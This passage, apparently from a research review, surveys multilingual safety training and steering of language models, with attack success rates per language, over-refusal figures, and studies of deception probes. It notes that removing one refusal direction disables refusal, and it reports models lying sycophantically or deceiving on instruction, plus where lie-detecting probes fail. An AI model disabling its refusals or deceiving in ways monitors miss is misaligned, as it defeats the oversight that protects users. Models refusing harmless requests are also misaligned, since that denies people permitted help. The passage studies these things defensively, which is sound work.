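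| Llama 3.1 8B | before | 15.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| | supervised | 1.7 | 6.4 | 14.1 |
| | then DPO | 2.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | before | 21.5 | 10.3 | 2.7 |
| | supervised | 4.3 | 10.3 | 28.4 |
| | then DPO | 2.9 | 10.1 | 19.8 |

In all three models, supervised training sharply cut attack success but increased refusals of harmless requests outside English. DPO then reduced those refusals while keeping attack success low. Apertus ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than before training, and Llama slightly more.

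Olmo did much worse. It refused harmless questions seven times as often as before in languages other than English, even after DPO, with no noticeable change in English. In Swahili, attack success fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. A developer who checked over-refusal only in English would have missed this increase.

Two checks suggest that the harmless-refusal figures are too high. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, and they often disagreed because a softened prompt still sounded harmful to them. Neuwinger and colleagues also re-scored answers from Apertus and Llama, counting only complete refusals. Most of the increase after supervised training then disappeared, because the models had mostly hedged or answered in part. The team did not re-score answers from Olmo, which had the largest increase.

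The gains extended to languages that were absent from training. In the 16 such languages, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, compared with a drop from 16.0% to 2.0% in the 43 non-English languages it was trained on. For Apertus, the rate in the held-out languages fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the two African languages among them improved less. The rate fell from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa and from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, while it ended at 2.1% or lower in each of the other 14.

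Including a language in the training data did not guarantee lower attack success either. Amharic was one of the 44 languages included, but the success rate of Amharic attacks on Olmo rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. This was the only increase among 177 combinations of model and language. Olmo may have been too weak in Amharic at first to write a usable harmful answer, and the training, which included helpful answers in Amharic, may have taught it to write one. Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

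### Languages left out of a narrower mix

Transfer is much less dependable when training covers only a few languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on harmful prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested the models in those languages and in six others that were absent from training, including Swahili.

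These are attack success rates, in per cent, before and after DPO on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers checked in each language:

| Language | In the training data | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 13.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Bengali | yes | 22.2 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Korean | no | 13.3 | 10.5 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
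| Javanese | no | 19.7 | 23.2 | 39.4 | 6.7 |
| Swahili | no | 94.9 | 94.9 | 69.5 | 53.3 |

After DPO, the attack success rate on Qwen was 94.9% in Swahili and near 10% in most other languages. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer is harmful or invalid, meaning irrelevant or not in natural sentences, so the Swahili rate doesn't show how often Qwen gave harmful answers. In the one DPO reply they print, the model mistook a Swahili question about prostitution for one about a wedding and then kept repeating a meaningless phrase. They don't separate harmful from invalid answers for DPO, but for their own method, about nine in ten of the Swahili failures on this model were invalid answers. Qwen's main problem in Swahili may be that it can barely write the language.

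With Llama 3, languages absent from the training data did not always improve less than those in it. Korean and Javanese improved at least as much, but Swahili did not.

Supervised training backfired more clearly in Llama 2. Attack success fell from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali, which was in the training data, but rose from 51.4% to 95.9% in Thai and from 32.1% to 94.9% in Swahili, neither of which was. Some of the answers counted as successful attacks may again be gibberish, because the model's score on a multilingual exam also fell, from 32.1% to 24.0%.

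Training can also damage a model's performance in a language in ways that a safety test does not measure. After DPO, Llama 3's exam score barely changed in English (62.5% to 61.6%) but fell from 36.4% to 17.4% in Swahili and from 30.6% to 13.0% in Yoruba. Guessing on a four-option exam would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many of the questions. Its Swahili score in school mathematics rose slightly during the same training, though.

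### Using English behaviour as the target

If a model already refuses well in English, training can copy that behaviour into other languages without relying on good preference data in each of them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do this by measuring how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one. For each language they define the reward gap as

RG = (log-probability of the safe answer) / (its length) − (log-probability of the unsafe answer) / (its length)

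with lengths counted in tokens, the word pieces that models read and write. In Llama 3.1 the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and only 0.04 in Bengali. A gap of 1.58 makes the safe answer about 4.9 times as probable per token as the unsafe one. At 0.04 the two are nearly equal. Attack success on the same 100 prompts was 9% in English, 15% in Arabic and 55% in Bengali.

Training then works as follows:

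1. It computes the English gap once, from a frozen copy of the model, and uses it as a fixed target.
2. It computes the gap for the same prompt and answers in another language, say Bengali.
3. It penalises the squared difference between the two, (β·RG_Bengali − RG_English)², where β is a scaling constant. With β = 1 and the gaps above, the penalty starts at (0.04 − 1.58)² = 2.37.
4. It adds a second penalty whenever the model's internal representation of the English prompt moves away from the frozen copy's, so that English does not deteriorate.

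The first penalty disappears when the Bengali gap reaches the target. DPO has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages, using machine translation. They compared reward-gap training with DPO on this data and reported the MultiJail results in per cent.

| Language | Before | DPO | Reward-gap training |
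|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

The DPO column is also a small test of stratified data, because Swahili had exactly as many examples as English. Swahili still got almost no benefit. On a second set of prompts, AdvBench-X, DPO cut attack success in Swahili from 48.6% to 18.2%, so the outcome depends partly on the prompts. Zhao and colleagues blame translation noise for the uneven results of ordinary preference training. Other evidence suggests that data quality can matter more than quantity. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 filtered translations matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones.

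Reward-gap training greatly reduced average attack success, but Zhao and colleagues found that either of two changes to the method raised it above the untrained model's 31.9%. It ended at 45.1% without the division by length, and at 42.1% when they replaced the penalty on internal representations with a more conventional one on output probabilities.

Qin and colleagues had less success with the method when they used it to train models on their four languages. It clearly beat DPO on Qwen3-8B. On Llama 3 it did worse than DPO on MultiJail (an average of 11.8% against 8.4%, where lower is better) but better on another set of prompts (4.4% against 8.6%). Llama 3's MultiJail rate in Bengali, one of the training languages, rose from 14.0% to 22.2%.

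Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public model trained with the method and found no benefit. The attack success rate, averaged over nine languages other than English, was 3.3% for the original Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9% for the trained version. Their judge counted only answers with harmful content, whereas Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant replies as successful attacks. Reward-gap training may therefore have turned many irrelevant replies into clear refusals while doing little to reduce harmful ones. That would still help Swahili speakers, but less than the results in the table suggest.

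### Self-distillation

Reward-gap training still needs a safe and an unsafe answer to every prompt in every language. Qin and colleagues designed a method that needs no written answers. They run two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student receives only the harmful prompt, for example in Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. In the better-performing version, the student writes a reply, and at every token the training compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's. The teacher stays frozen.

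Most tokens in a refusal have little to do with whether it is a refusal, so the training mainly corrects tokens where the teacher is confident and the student's prediction differs. Each token's weight is the teacher's certainty (on a scale from 0 to 1) multiplied by one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's most probable token. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95 and the teacher's certainty is the same, the weight is 0.045.

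On Llama 3, this lowered average attack success on MultiJail from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which was still absent from training, it fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Exam scores stayed the same. On Qwen3-8B, the Swahili rate fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%, but invalid answers made up 61.0 points of the remaining rate and unsafe answers 6.7.

When the teacher was given only the instruction to reason in English, without the English version of the prompt, Llama 3's average ended at 8.0% instead of 2.0%. Showing the teacher a ready-made refusal did worse still, at 11.6%, and the exam score fell from 48.2% to 18.6%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the student then learned a shortcut to the refusal instead of the judgement behind it. Refusals from an outside teacher carry a similar risk. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study that trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, a stronger model.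 Without filtering, attack success rose by as much as 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous.

### Consistency training

A third way to use English is to make the model represent a prompt similarly in every language. Bu and colleagues proposed this in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026), which Lemofouet and colleagues summarise. The method runs the same prompt through the model in several languages and takes an internal vector for each version. It adds a penalty to ordinary safety training when those vectors point in different directions. The safety training can use English answers alone, so only the prompts need translating.

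Suppose the vector for an English prompt is (3, 4), for its Swahili version (4, 3) and for its Yoruba version (4, −3). The cosine between the English and Swahili vectors is 24/25 = 0.96, so they already point in nearly the same direction and the penalty is small. The cosine between the English and Yoruba vectors is 0, so training would turn the Yoruba vector towards the others. If refusal depends on the vector's direction, a training update that teaches the model to refuse the English prompt should then teach it to refuse the Yoruba one too.

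According to the review, the method improved transfer across languages and tasks. The review gives no attack success rates, so it can't be used to compare the method with the other two.

With reward-gap training, self-distillation and consistency training, how well the model serves a language no longer depends on that language's share of the answers. But all three methods assume that the model's English behaviour is the right target. That would be a poor assumption for Llama 3.3, which failed most often in English, or for a request whose harm depends on local knowledge that English data lack.

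### Weighting the worst-served group

Developers can also leave the data alone and change how much each part counts. In ordinary DPO, a group with N_g of the N pairs has a weight of N_g/N. Ramesh and colleagues, whose method tells the model which group an annotator belongs to, combine this with a worst-group objective. They call it group robust preference optimization. If L_g is the average DPO loss in group g, the method looks for the model that minimises

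max_g L_g

Only the group with the highest loss counts at any moment. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the method works with an equivalent problem. It gives each group an adjustable weight α_g, with all the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the model that minimises

max_α Σ α_g L_g

This is a game between two players. One adjusts the weights to make the total loss as high as possible, which means moving weight to the worst-served groups. The other adjusts the model to make it as low as possible. Each training step has three parts:

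1. Draw a group at random, with probability N_g/N, and then draw one preference pair from it. Call the model's loss on that pair ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight α_g by exp(η·ℓ·N/N_g), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on that pair, with the usual step multiplied by α_g·N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g compensates for how rarely a small group is drawn. Suppose 95% of the pairs are in English and 5% in Amharic, both groups start with a weight of 0.5, and η is 0.01. An Amharic pair is drawn about once in 20 draws, but the factor makes it count 20 times as much. If the loss stays at 0.2 in English and 1.2 in Amharic, then after 100 draws the ratio of the Amharic weight to the English weight grows by a factor of about e^(0.01 × 100 × (1.2 − 0.2)) = 2.7. The Amharic weight is then 0.73, and after 300 draws it is 0.95. Once training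 lowers the Amharic loss below the English loss, the weights move back.

The same factor makes the method sensitive to bad data in rare groups. With an Amharic weight of 0.73, each Amharic pair moves the model 0.73 × 20 = 14.6 times as far as in unweighted training, while each English pair moves it 0.28 times as far. The weighting amplifies a mistranslated Amharic pair as much as a good one, and machine translation makes more such errors in the languages with the fewest pairs.

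Ramesh and colleagues proved that the game has a stable solution when training changes only the model's last layer, because the loss is then convex. The proof does not cover training all the layers.

They tried the method on synthetic data and on language models fine-tuned with opinion data from groups around the world. Compared with ordinary methods, they report better results for the worst-served groups, smaller differences in loss between groups and more accurate predictions of preferences. This is good evidence that the method helps when groups disagree about which answer is better. Requests for help with fraud in a rare language are a different problem, since nearly everyone would prefer the same answer. Zhao and colleagues and Qin and colleagues compared many versions of DPO on such requests, but not this one. They did test rDPO and R-DPO, whose names could be mistaken for it, but rDPO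 guards against mislabelled pairs, R-DPO guards against a preference for long answers, and neither uses group labels.

Ramesh and colleagues also warn that the worst-group objective can be too conservative and lower average performance. If one group's preferences are noisy or contradictory, its loss may stay high whatever the model does, and it would receive most of the weight indefinitely. They propose a version that balances the worst-group loss against the average loss.

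### Why weights may do little in a large model

Group weights matter only while improving the model on one group makes it worse on another. A model large enough to fit every training example has no such tradeoff. If it fits them all, its training loss is close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups changes almost nothing.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues studied the worst-group objective in image and text classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Their large networks fitted the training data in every group but still did badly on new examples from the rare groups, a problem that the training loss does not show. The worst-group objective began to help once the researchers also stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large network weights more heavily or by ending training early.

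This applies to some safety training runs more than others. Neuwinger and colleagues went through their supervised data only once, which gave the model less opportunity to memorise it. Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 700 pairs, few enough that the model could plausibly fit them all.

Conflicting preferences are a partial exception. When groups prefer opposite answers to an identical prompt, no model can fit both, so the group weights determine which group is served worse. The weights matter less again once the prompt names the group.

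Prompts in rare languages seldom pose that conflict, and the RefusEU runs suggest that a lot can depend instead on how well the model generalises. The same 8B model, when trained on 2,889 examples in the language of the test, ended with an attack success rate of 1.6% in Slovenian and 8.1% in Latvian. If it had already fitted the Latvian examples, giving them more weight would not have closed that gap. More varied Latvian examples or a base model that reads Latvian better might close it.

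## Steering experiments with one shared direction

Steering with a fixed vector adds the same shift to a model's activations for every prompt, whether the prompt is in Latvian or English. In experiments on open models, most of them small, the effects were uneven across prompts.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

One common recipe starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. If a_i⁺ and a_i⁻ are the model's activations at the two answers to question i, the steering vector is the mean difference over N questions:

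v = (1/N) Σ (a_i⁺ − a_i⁻)

This steering vector is a difference of means, computed like the refusal direction but without the rescaling. Averaging removes anything specific to one question from the vector, but its effect still varies from prompt to prompt because the model's later layers process the altered activation together with the rest of the prompt.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, with most sets covering a single behaviour. For each question, they recorded how strongly the model preferred the wanted answer at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line to the results. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope, which means that steering moved the model away from the wanted answer.

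Part of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had shuffled the options so that the wanted answer was "A" as often as "B" in the data used to build each vector, but this did not make the vectors equally effective for both. Some worked much better when the wanted answer was "A", and others when it was "B".

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the training prompts for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B. Every version pushed the model in the intended direction on average, but on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the version, steering pushed it the opposite way. For individual behaviours, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures include even slight drops in preference for the wanted answer, so steering presumably changed the model's actual answer for the worse less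 often.

Disagreement among the individual differences a_i⁺ − a_i⁻ was the best warning sign. Suppose two questions give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (2, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the mean is (1, 0), the cosines are only 0.45, and most of the difference between the two answers has cancelled out. Behaviours with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the wanted and unwanted answers overlapped less along the vector.

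Braun concludes in the follow-up thesis that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours the model does not represent along a single direction. Both studies used one model and multiple-choice questions, so the link may be weaker in ordinary conversation. Still, the check needs only the examples used to build the vector, and a developer could run it separately for each language before steering.

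### Refusal directions across languages

Refusal looked like a good candidate for a shared direction. Working in English, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one direction from a chat model largely disabled refusal, while adding it made the model refuse even harmless instructions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the prompts into 13 other languages. In each of several languages, they computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested it on all the other languages. Adding the English, German or Thai direction to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero in most languages. Removing a direction gave a matching result. Among languages in which the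 models already refused reliably, the choice of source language made little difference.

Yoruba was the exception: Gemma 2 9B complied with 58% of harmful requests in Yoruba before the researchers added the English direction and 28% afterwards. Yoruba was also the only clearly rare language in the set, so Ivanova repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with before and after adding the English direction.

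| Language | Model | Before | After | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | Qwen2.5-14B | 24 | 1 | 23 | 96% |
| Bashkir | Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 41 | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik | Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 43 | 49 | 53% |
| Yoruba | Gemma 2 9B | 58 | 28 | 30 | 52% |

Ivanova describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, and a model that still complies with four in ten harmful requests is not safe. But compliance fell by about twice as many percentage points in these languages as in Belarusian, where it started at only 24%. Steering did not increase compliance in any of the four languages.

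The table covers harmful prompts only. Since the same direction makes models refuse harmless instructions in English, some of the gain may come from indiscriminate refusal, as it did when Aziz and colleagues applied AdaSteer in Amharic. A gate could reduce refusals of harmless instructions.

### Directions taken from rare languages

Ivanova also computed directions from Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested them by removing them and measuring how much more often the model complied. In Bashkir, compliance starts at 88%, so it can rise by at most 12 points. She corrected for this ceiling by dividing each change by the largest possible rise. A rise from 88% to 94% therefore counts as half the possible effect, as does a rise from 20% to 60%.

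By this measure, the English direction had over 80% of its possible effect in both Bashkir and Tajik. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%, although removing a refusal direction should raise compliance.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language. But the Tajik direction is an exception in her figures. It had no effect in Tajik but had 63% of its possible effect in Belarusian, slightly more than the Belarusian direction had in Tajik (56%). It therefore carries some usable information about refusal.

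A shortage of suitable examples could explain the weak directions. The procedure, which Ivanova took from Wang and colleagues, discards harmful prompts that the model shows no tendency to refuse, which may leave few prompts where the model complies with nine requests in ten. The signal may also lie at a different depth in Bashkir and Tajik, so a layer chosen on English data may suit them badly. Ivanova used layer 30 for English and Belarusian, but the Bashkir signal best matched the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at about layers 20 to 25.

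Poor translation is another possible cause. Ivanova translated the prompts by machine and checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident about Bashkir. An automatic classifier labelled the answers, and all the results come from one model.

### Whether similar directions predict successful steering

Adding the English direction cut compliance in Bashkir by more than half, even though the two languages' directions had a cosine of about −0.01 at layer 30. Under the averaged-vector arithmetic, where the effect is the dot product with a language's own direction, it would have had almost no effect. Later layers presumably respond to the English direction even when the prompt produces little of it.

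In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared the harmful-minus-harmless difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with the English direction and calculated how much of the English direction each language retained. For example, if the English difference is (4, 0) and another language's is (1, 2), the second language retains 25%, because its component along the English direction is 1 and the English component is 4.

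At layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, every language retained less than 10%, except Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. Several figures were slightly negative. The prompts were better than in most such studies, because native speakers corrected the translations and wrote local versions. Oppong and colleagues infer that English safety training barely transfers to these languages. But they did not steer the models, and the Bashkir result shows that an English direction can work even when the geometry suggests it won't.

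How well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts is also an unreliable guide. Ivanova measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two kinds of prompt form tighter, more distinct clusters. Belarusian scored 0.17, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05, which fits the steering results. But in the Llama model that Wang and colleagues tested, Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), even though the model refused far more reliably in German.

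### Four Nigerian languages, Swahili and Arabic

Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, measured harmless refusal as well, for most of the models tested. The method uses one English direction v, scaled to length one, but varies the size of the push. It sets a floor α and raises any activation that scores below the floor:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·v) v

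With α = 70, a prompt that scores 50 gets a push of 20, and one that scores 80 gets none. Harmless prompts usually score lower than harmful ones, so they tend to get the larger push, the reverse of what a developer would want.

The table shows refusal rates at the highest floor Faruna tried on Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent. Selectivity is in percentage points.

| Language | Harmful refusal before | Harmful refusal after | Harmless refusal after | Selectivity after |
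|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Steering helped in Igbo and Igala. Refusals of harmful prompts rose even more in Hausa than in Igala, but the steered model also refused half of the harmless Hausa prompts, so it barely distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Arabic, steering towards refusal made the model refuse less. On Llama 3 8B, the method was useless in practice because the steered model refused 96% to 100% of harmless prompts in every language.

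These refusal rates are probably overestimates. Faruna read 128 outputs and found that in the smaller models, most apparent refusals were replies in which the model said it was unsure of the language. Llama 3.1 70B did better, refusing nearly every harmful prompt in the four Nigerian languages, and most of the Yoruba and Igala refusals that Faruna read were genuine. But Faruna did not measure how often that model refused harmless prompts.

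The Arabic result would be the clearest case here of a shared refusal direction backfiring, and the reported drop was even larger on the 70B model, at 20 points. But the result conflicts with earlier work. Wang and colleagues found that unsteered Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 16.3% of harmful Arabic requests, whereas Faruna found that the same model refused only 11%. Differences in prompts, settings or scoring must explain much of the gap.

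Faruna's figures also contain an error. The paper states that steering lowered Arabic refusal in every model, but one of its tables gives a rise of 21 points for Llama 3 8B. The listed starting rate is 90%, so the rate after steering would be an impossible 111%. Another team would need to repeat the Arabic test before anyone could rely on the result.

### Building the vector from more than one language

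Developers can also change which languages supply the vector. Two studies compared the options, though neither steered refusal.

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built vectors from words that people had rated as very positive or very negative. They subtracted the mean activation of the negative words from that of the positive ones. One vector used only the English word list. The other combined the lists for 11 languages, so it resembles a vector built from stratified data.

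They steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters as the models continued neutral sentences. A continuation counted as a success if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. These are the average success rates over the three models, in per cent:

| Languages tested | English vector | Multilingual vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 57.9 | 56.8 |
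| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 17.4 | 17.9 |

The multilingual vector helped most in the middle group, where the success rate for Basque in Gemma 3 rose from 54.7% to 60.7%. The scarcest languages gained little on average, though Hausa improved clearly in Gemma 3 (54.6% to 58.9%) and Sundanese fell slightly in Llama 3.2 (7.5% to 5.9%). The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of vector, since the success rate for Hausa was no more than 10% in either of the other two models. Chinese fell the most with the shared vector, from 53.4% to 48.0% in Qwen 3.

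Strong steering with the English vector often turned the text into gibberish, particularly in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the English vector is too long for languages whose activations are small. The multilingual vector is shorter because it averages over languages whose vectors point in different directions, and it was generally more stable. But it could still be too long. In Gemma 3, it was about 2.5 times the length of a typical Javanese activation, and at full strength it made the text incoherent in some lower-resource languages.

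Laurent and colleagues tried only three steering strengths, none below 0.5, so some of the multilingual vector's advantage may come from its length rather than a better direction. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment. Native speakers checked samples of its judgements, but the researchers warn that it may be less reliable in Javanese and Sundanese.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B worked maths problems in English, followed by a new problem in another language. For each language, they computed a vector from the mean difference between parallel texts in that language and in English. Adding this vector shifts the model's activations towards that language. They then replaced it with the vector of the nearest language, the vector of the farthest language or a random direction. They rescaled the vectors so that differences in length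 would not affect the comparison. Nearness here means similarity between the vectors, and by this measure Swahili was the nearest language to Basque. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Vector added | Average over 12 languages | Basque |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 32.1 |
| The language's own | 65.9 | 36.9 |
| Nearest language's | 63.6 | 29.8 |
| Farthest language's | 62.1 | 27.4 |
| Random direction | 62.4 | 33.7 |

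On average, a language's own vector worked best, and a near neighbour's worked better than a distant one's. Basque did worse with either borrowed vector than with none. However, the scores are consistent with a test of 84 questions per language, so Basque's drop with the Swahili vector would amount to two questions.

Steering with random directions also helped, which is another reason for caution. For each language, Kirtane and Huang tried up to 96 combinations of layer, strength and position on a separate set of questions, and kept a combination only if it improved results on that set. Some of the improvement may come from this search, or from disturbing the model in almost any way. Steering with a language's own vector gained 3.4 points more than steering with a random direction. The nearest language's vector gained only 1.2 points more, or about one question in 84.

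The own-language vector does not require much task data. Kirtane and Huang also computed vectors from general sentences translated into each language, and steering with these beat the unsteered model in most settings. For a rare language, a modest set of translated sentences may be easier to obtain than worked maths problems.

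## Probes tested outside the domains they were trained on

Like a steering vector, a probe applies one fixed direction to every prompt, though it cannot push the model the wrong way. On subjects or formats missing from its training data, it works only if that direction still separates the two classes. Most of the evidence comes from research on lie detection and on requests for help with cyberattacks.

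### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truthfulness probes transfer between domains in Llama-3.3-70B. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical.

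They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science exam question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In the honest comparison cases, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements then break the user's expectation, so they labelled these as lies.

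Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, barely better than chance.

The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying did worse than chance when Ying and colleagues tested it on the five kinds of truth. It scored 0.28, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it ranked a true and a false statement in the wrong order 72% of the time. Reversing its outputs would raise the score to 0.72, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new domain to know that they should be reversed.

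A probe trained on all the domains together did well in every domain, about as well as the best single-domain probe. So there was a direction that worked in all of them, even though training on one domain at a time had not found it.

A small example shows how pooling can find such a direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 higher for lies than for true statements in both domains, A and B. The second is 3 higher for lies in A but 3 lower in B. The probe's direction is the average activation for lies minus the average activation for true statements in its training data.

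| Share of data from A | Direction | Lies score higher in A by | Lies score higher in B by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (2, 3) | 13 | −5 |
| 95% | (2, 2.7) | 12.1 | −4.1 |
| 50% | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |

When each domain supplies half the data, the misleading second number cancels out and the probe works in both. When only 5% of the data comes from B, the probe still scores true statements higher than lies there. This kind of probe needs at least 28% of its data from B to score lies higher. Logistic regression, which Ying and colleagues used, can learn to ignore a misleading number even when the shares are more unequal, but training penalizes reliance on that number less when few examples show that it misleads.

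Their result therefore supports pooling when every domain is well represented. Each of the five kinds of truth had between about 1,200 and 4,000 examples, so it is unclear whether a probe would work as well on a domain with 1% of the data. Ying and colleagues also warn that a broadly trained probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

Good transfer between subjects can also be misleading if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

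Training a model further can widen the gap between domains. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama 70B, which had learned only to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version. A developer who checks a probe on one version of a model would therefore need to check it again after more training.

### Predicting which probes transfer

The ordinary cosine between two probes' directions predicted transfer poorly. Llama 70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 200 of them. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions, which lowers their cosine, and still give the same scores.

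Ying and colleagues instead weighted the comparison by how much the activations vary in each direction. If w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, the similarity is

(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Suppose two probes have directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) in a space with two independent dimensions, whose variances are 100 and 1. Their ordinary cosine is −24/26 = −0.92, so they seem nearly opposite. Their similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 25)/(100 + 25) = 0.6, because the dimension in which they differ hardly varies.

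Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For example, the probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth, although most such pairs had an ordinary cosine near zero.

The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain why it predicts so well. If probe B is nearly perfect in its own domain, a probe whose scores closely follow B's will also do well there. But a developer needs labelled examples from the new domain to train probe B, and could use the same examples to test probe A directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for early warning of one.

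The work by Ying and colleagues also casts some doubt on using the ordinary cosine to compare languages. Ivanova's English refusal direction worked in Bashkir even though its cosine with the Bashkir direction was near zero. A weighted comparison might have shown that the two directions had more in common, though they tested the weighted measure only on probes.

### Good detectors and good steering vectors

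The direction that detected lies in every domain was a poor steering vector. Ying and colleagues extracted general and domain-specific directions from the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then added each to the model's activations while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Both effects were small. On average, domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 (about a 5% increase in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease).

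One likely reason is that the questions were all factual. Most of the domain-specific directions came from factual data, whereas the general direction mixed in features of sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even worse than the general one. The experiment may therefore show only that a steering vector works best when it comes from a similar domain, much as Kirtane and Huang found that a language's own vector worked best on average.

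Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found a similar split between detection and steering in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive (instructed deception), while others only gave it a reason to (spontaneous deception). Probes trained on spontaneous deception separated honest from deceptive answers under instruction with 98.0% accuracy (averaged over the two classes), but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous deception. Directions from instructed deception usually worked better for steering.

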